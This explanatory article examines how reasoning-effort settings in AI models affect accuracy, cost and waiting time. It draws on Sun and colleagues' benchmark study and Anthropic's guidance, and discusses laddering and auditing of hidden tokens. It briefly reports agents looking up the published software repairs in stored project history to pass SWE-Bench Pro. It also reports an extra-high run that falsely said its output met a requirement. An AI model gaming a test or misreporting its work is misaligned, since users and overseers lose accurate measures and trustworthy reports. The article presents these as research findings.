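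Most people would probably just say how much reasoning they want, but such requests have less effect on Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Fable 5.1 but didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Users of Anthropic's app can instead choose an effort level from a menu, though Anthropic warns them that higher levels take longer and use up their allowance sooner.

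The amount of thinking at a given level varies between models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic tells programmers to test the levels again when they change models. It also advises them to start Fable 5.2 at high, which already gives most of its capability, and to go higher only where they have measured a gain. A company with thousands of similar requests can run such tests, but a person with one question can't.

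### What does a higher setting buy?

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on eight models: GPT-5.6-sol, terra and luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models. They used four benchmarks. AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts at each) and GPQA (198 questions, four attempts at each) need a single response per attempt. In Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (44 software repairs), the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many calls. Each model attempted each of these agent tasks once per setting.

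The table shows how accuracy changed for four of the models between their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The highest setting was max for Inkling and Kimi K3, but extra high for the GPT models because max was too expensive to test. The software figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark that stops agents from looking up the published repairs.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
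|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% to 96.7% | 81.8% to 90.0% | 49.4% to 70.8% | 47.7% to 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% to 99.7% | 91.0% to 93.1% | 76.4% to 82.0% | 59.1% to 59.1% |
| Inkling | 77.7% to 94.3% | 65.3% to 87.9% | 31.5% to 37.1% | 25.0% to 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% to 90.7% | 84.2% to 94.3% | 77.5% to 73.0% | 54.5% to 70.5% |

Higher effort usually helped, but by very different amounts. Luna gained 21 percentage points on the AIME problems, while sol gained only 3 because it already solved nearly all of them at low effort.

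#### Do models lose tasks they could solve before?

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at the high reasoning setting and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Chance alone could easily produce these reversals. If the extra effort made no difference to the 13 tasks whose results changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would still occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Reversals still occurred, at rates comparable to chance. A task that a model solves 30% of the time at both settings has a 76% chance of at least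 one success in four runs at the lower setting and a 24% chance of none at the higher setting, so it will be counted as lost about 18% of the time.

A user can pay for a higher effort setting and fail at a task that a lower setting would have solved. But running the same setting twice would also produce such reversals, so they don't show that longer reasoning made the model worse at those tasks.

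#### The price of easy tasks

The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest in the most extreme case. From low to extra high, the cost of such tasks on Terminal-Bench rose by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

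Sun and colleagues' conclusion that higher effort does not increase success on these tasks is too strong for AIME and GPQA, where they count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model that solved an AIME problem once in ten attempts at low effort and every time at extra high would count as having solved it at both. Higher effort could therefore have made the model much more reliable, which matters to a user who asks only once.

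Agents become expensive partly because each call processes the history of the task again. If every call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent that makes 15 calls processes 120,000 tokens in total, and one that makes 28 calls processes 406,000, or 3.4 times as many. GPT-5.6-sol's charges for reading input rose similarly, from $0.17 to $0.60, as its average number of calls on the software repairs rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

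Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. On one set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6-luna took more steps to reach the same result without reasoning. It made an average of 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

#### More looking up and more checking

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the stored history of each software project could contain the actual repair. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. Outside a test, finding an existing repair may be what a user wants. But a programmer who chose extra high because of the original scores would overestimate how much it helps with new problems.

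On the corrected benchmark, all eight models also checked their work more at higher effort, whether they went on to pass or fail. These checks could be wrong. In one Terminal-Bench task, sol's extra-high run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own test of it. The low-effort run passed. Anthropic has similarly seen Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes start other agents to review its work at higher effort, and these agents can account for a large part of the bill.

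### Is effort a multiplier or a ceiling?

Sun and colleagues describe effort as something like a fixed multiplier on computation, while Hu and Wang describe it as a ceiling. The two views predict different token use on easy problems. If a model finishes a sum in 300 tokens, it would still use 300 under any ceiling high enough to allow it, while a setting that tripled computation would raise that to 900.

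Tasks that models solved at every setting still cost more at higher settings, which is evidence against a ceiling, at least for agents. But Hu and Wang's arithmetic traces were about as long at low effort as at high, which is evidence against a multiplier. The difference may come from the tasks, since an agent repairing software can always run another test, while a short sum leaves little to check. Any multiplier also varies. On the corrected software repairs alone, the cost ratio between the highest and lowest settings ranged from 1.8 to 25.6, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less at max than at high.

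Developers also build their effort settings in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget, so the budget is a true ceiling. GPT-OSS learned to respond to effort keywords in its instructions. Inkling's training combined an adjustable effort value with a penalty for every token. Of the three, this is the closest to the λ in Wu and colleagues' objective.

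An ideal setting would control λ, the minimum gain that justifies more reasoning. Raising the setting would lower λ, so the model would reason longer wherever the gain now exceeded that minimum. Where more reasoning gained nothing, it would stop at the same point as before. OpenAI's statement that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks doesn't show that they work this way. Suppose raising the setting takes a model from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens on a hard task, and from 300 to 900 on a simple task that needs only 300. The model still uses fewer tokens on the simple task, but it wastes 600 of them.

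### Choosing effort one task at a time

Sun and colleagues found that letting models choose their own effort setting for each task had no consistent advantage over picking settings at random. They showed each model a task description and asked for the lowest effort at which it believed it could solve the task. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 matched the random policy's 79.5% success rate and saved 3.1% of the cost.

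This tested quick judgement, since the prompt told the models not to attempt the task or explain their choice, and most of them ran at low effort. More thought might have improved their choices, but it would also have used some of the tokens they were supposed to save. The result fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at predicting, from a task's description alone, whether they will succeed and how many tokens they will need.

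#### Starting low and escalating

The alternative is to raise the effort only after the model fails. In what Sun and colleagues call naive laddering, the model first tries a task at its lowest effort. If the attempt fails a check, the model starts again at its highest effort, and the user pays for both attempts.

Compared with always using the highest effort, laddering saved a median of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs. On Terminal-Bench, it helped all eight models solve more tasks but lowered the cost for only four. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%.

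The method's success rate could not have been lower than that of the highest setting. The researchers reconstructed it from existing runs, and a task counts as solved if either the low run or the high run succeeded. Laddering therefore gets a second chance that a single high-effort run doesn't. To separate this advantage from the benefit of escalating, they compared three ways of making up to two attempts on DeepSWE. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol:

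| First attempt, then second if needed | Success | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

The right choice depends on how much a solved task is worth to the user. Escalating instead of retrying at low effort raises the success rate by 17.2 percentage points and costs $2.11 more per task attempted, or about $12 for each additional task solved. Starting at extra high effort adds another 3.1 points for another $2.25 per attempt, or about $73 for each additional task solved. Retrying at low effort therefore makes sense if a solved task is worth $5, escalating if it is worth $40, and starting at extra high if it is worth $200.

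All of this requires a reliable check. The experiments used the benchmarks' own answers and tests, which catch every failure by definition. But if a low-effort attempt is right 60% of the time and the check accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, 10% of tasks end with a wrong answer that nobody retries. A programmer often has tests to run, but someone who asks for advice on a contract usually has no such check. The model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute when it barely differs between right and wrong answers.

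A failure can sometimes show people what to change before they retry. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends higher effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway. It recommends a more capable model if Claude had the information it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. Otherwise, it suggests treating effort as a general preference rather than adjusting it for every task. This is sensible advice for someone who can see what the agent did, and the self-selection results suggest that guessing the level for each task in advance would gain little.

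#### What is waiting worth?

A bill for tokens leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues added it with the formula

full cost = token charges + hourly wage × tokens written / (3,600 × tokens per second)

They valued users' time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. If a model writes 20,000 tokens at 50 per second, the user waits 400 seconds, which is worth $3.73. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the tokens cost 80 cents.

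On agent tasks that models solved at every setting, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the full cost. When waiting was included, the saving from laddering on Terminal-Bench rose from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6-terra and fell from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3.

These figures assume that the user does nothing else while the model works. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the time for other things, but cite evidence that some users of coding agents sit idle and that switching between tasks can be stressful. They based the value of time on wages and didn't ask users how long they would wait for a better answer. An average wage can't represent both someone who leaves an agent running overnight, and loses almost nothing by waiting, and someone in a live conversation who may mind a ten-second pause.

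### Why can't users judge what they bought?

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even after they have it. After a car repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the second new part. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort works the same way. A correct answer at extra high effort shows that the model solved the problem, but the user never sees what would have happened at low effort. Running the task again at low effort costs more, and one extra run wouldn't settle the question because results vary by chance.

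Companies also hide most of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't return even a summary by default. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but they pay for all the original reasoning tokens either way. Anthropic and OpenAI report how many tokens went into thinking, but users can't confirm the count.

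#### Auditing the count

One evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on ARC puzzles cost $66,772, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that more than 60% of this paid for hidden reasoning. If OpenAI had overstated the hidden tokens by 30%, the overcharge would have been about $12,000. The researchers don't claim that this happened.

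One proposal is to train a small model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. An auditor would then check whether the provider's counts are consistently higher than the estimates across many requests. On mathematics problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek models, about 64% of the estimates were within a third of the true length. That is too inaccurate to dispute one bill, though errors in both directions may partly cancel over thousands of requests. The method also requires the provider to release genuine examples of its reasoning for training. It tests only whether the count is accurate, so it would not catch a provider that truthfully reported 10,000 tokens when 2,000 would have been enough.

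#### Comparing prices

Users can't rely on the listed price per token to predict what they will pay either. Sun and colleagues cite *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use, because models differ in how much they reason and how many steps they take. They also cite *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studied how many tokens coding agents use and how well this can be predicted. It found that agents use more tokens reading input than writing output, so a forecast of the reasoning trace alone would miss most of an agent's token use.

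In the effort study, which model cost less depended on the benchmark. Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME cost $3.00, compared with $72.40 for GPT-5.6-sol. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek cost $510.30, compared with $165.10 for sol. The runs weren't identical, since DeepSeek's included its max setting and had a longer time limit. Still, someone who chose DeepSeek for its low cost on mathematics could have faced an unexpectedly large bill on other tasks.

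### Is it worth paying for reasoning that people can read?

Sun and colleagues want companies to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls, so that users can confirm they received what they paid for. Readable reasoning could also help users decide whether to trust an answer, but a penalty on length doesn't account for this benefit. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and 500 extra tokens of explanation, which cost 2 cents at Fable 5.2's price, let the nurse catch half of its errors. She then acts on a wrong answer 5% of the time instead of 10%, although the model's accuracy stays the same.

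Users have reason to want to see a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In AbstentionBench, the reasoning traces often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would have no warning.

There are good arguments against showing full reasoning traces. Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse, and Wang and colleagues point out that full traces would help rivals copy a model. A trace may also not reflect the computation that produced the answer. And most people wouldn't read it. A 10,000-token trace costs 40 cents, but it is about 7,500 words long and takes half an hour to read, time worth about $17 at the average wage.

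A short justification in the answer avoids most of these problems. It could list the patient weight the model assumed, the guideline it used and the calculation. The nurse could check these against the patient's chart or the guideline, so the justification would be useful even if it didn't faithfully record how the model reached the dose. However, it would not show whether the model needed 10,000 tokens to reach that dose.

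### What would a control that fits need?

Users would first need a way to say what a better answer is worth, which depends partly on the harm a wrong one would do. A setting like "high" doesn't show whether the user values accuracy or just has a hard problem. Suppose a right answer is worth $2, a wrong one does $10 of damage, and declining to answer is worth nothing. The model should then answer only if it is more than 83% sure, so at 70% it should decline. If more reasoning would raise its chance of being right to 90%, answering would be worth 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $10 = $0.80, and the user should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for that reasoning. If a wrong answer did no damage, the same improvement would be worth 40 cents. Few people want to fill in dollar amounts before asking a question, but they could say whether they plan to act on the answer and when they need it.

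They would also need an honest forecast of the cost. Models predict their own token use badly, so the forecast should be a range that narrows as the work progresses. The provider is better placed to make it than the model, because it has records of many similar requests. Users can't check hidden reasoning, but they could check these forecasts against their bills, provided that the token counts are accurate. For example, a company might forecast that nine in ten requests of a certain kind will cost less than 50 cents.

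Finally, users would need to be able to interrupt the model or extend its work. An output cap is a crude way to interrupt, because the user may pay for the reasoning and get no answer. Budget forcing shows that a model can be made to answer from an unfinished trace, so a stop button could return the best answer so far. Extending the work is harder. Laddering discards the first attempt and starts again, while continuing the same trace would save tokens but might carry an early mistake forward. An offer to continue would be most useful if it came with an estimate, such as a 70% chance that the current answer is right and an 80% chance after five more minutes. The nurse could then decide quickly, as long as both percentages were accurate.
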